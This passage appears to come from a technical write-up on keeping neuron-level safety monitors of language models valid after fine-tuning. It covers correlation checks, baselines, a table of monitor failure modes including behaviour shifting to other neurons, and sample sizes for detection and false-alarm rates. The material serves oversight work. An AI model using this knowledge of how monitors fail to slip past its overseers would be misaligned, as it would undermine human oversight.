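The fixed texts should include both web pages and instructions, because a check that used only web text could miss changes from instruction tuning. *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures* (2025) compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-9B. The two models' activations were similar throughout the network on web text but differed in the later layers on instructions.

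The texts also need many examples of what each neuron is supposed to detect. Suppose a neuron's value is 10 higher on the one token in 10,000 that it detects, and otherwise fluctuates with a standard deviation of 0.5. If fine-tuning removes the strong response but leaves the fluctuations unchanged, the correlation between the neuron's values before and after fine-tuning is still 0.98. If the tokens it detects make up 5% of the texts instead, the correlation falls to 0.22.

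A baseline helps show whether a correlation is specific to the neuron. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) compares neurons across models and subtracts the correlation they have with a randomly rotated version of the other model's layer. An overseer can apply the same rotation to the updated model's values. They can also correlate the neuron's old values with those of every other neuron in the updated layer, in case the best match is now a different neuron.

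Correlation alone can't detect a change of scale or a constant shift, because doubling a neuron's values or adding 1 to all of them leaves the correlation unchanged. The table shows what an overseer would expect to see for each failure.

| Failure | Correlation with old values | Alarms on harmless text | Detection on fresh examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning changes | Falls | May change | Falls |
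| Scale shifts | Stays high | Rise or fall | Changes, but a new threshold can restore it |
| Behavior moves to other neurons | May stay high | May stay the same | Falls |
| Numbering loses its meaning | Close to the baseline | May change | Usually close to chance |

An overseer can detect that a behavior has moved elsewhere only by using the labeled examples, which must include the behavior in its current form. If a monitor catches 90% of harmful texts, testing it on 300 of them measures that rate with a standard error of 1.7 percentage points. Measuring a low false-alarm rate requires a larger sample. If none of 3,000 independent harmless texts triggers the alarm, the overseer can be about 95% confident that the true false-alarm rate is below 0.1%.

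If fine-tuning has changed only the scale of a neuron's activations, the overseer can reset the monitor's threshold using harmless text. If it has changed what the neuron means, Duan's method of mapping new activations to old ones might recover the original reading, though Duan tested it only on probes. The repaired monitor would depend on many neurons instead of one.
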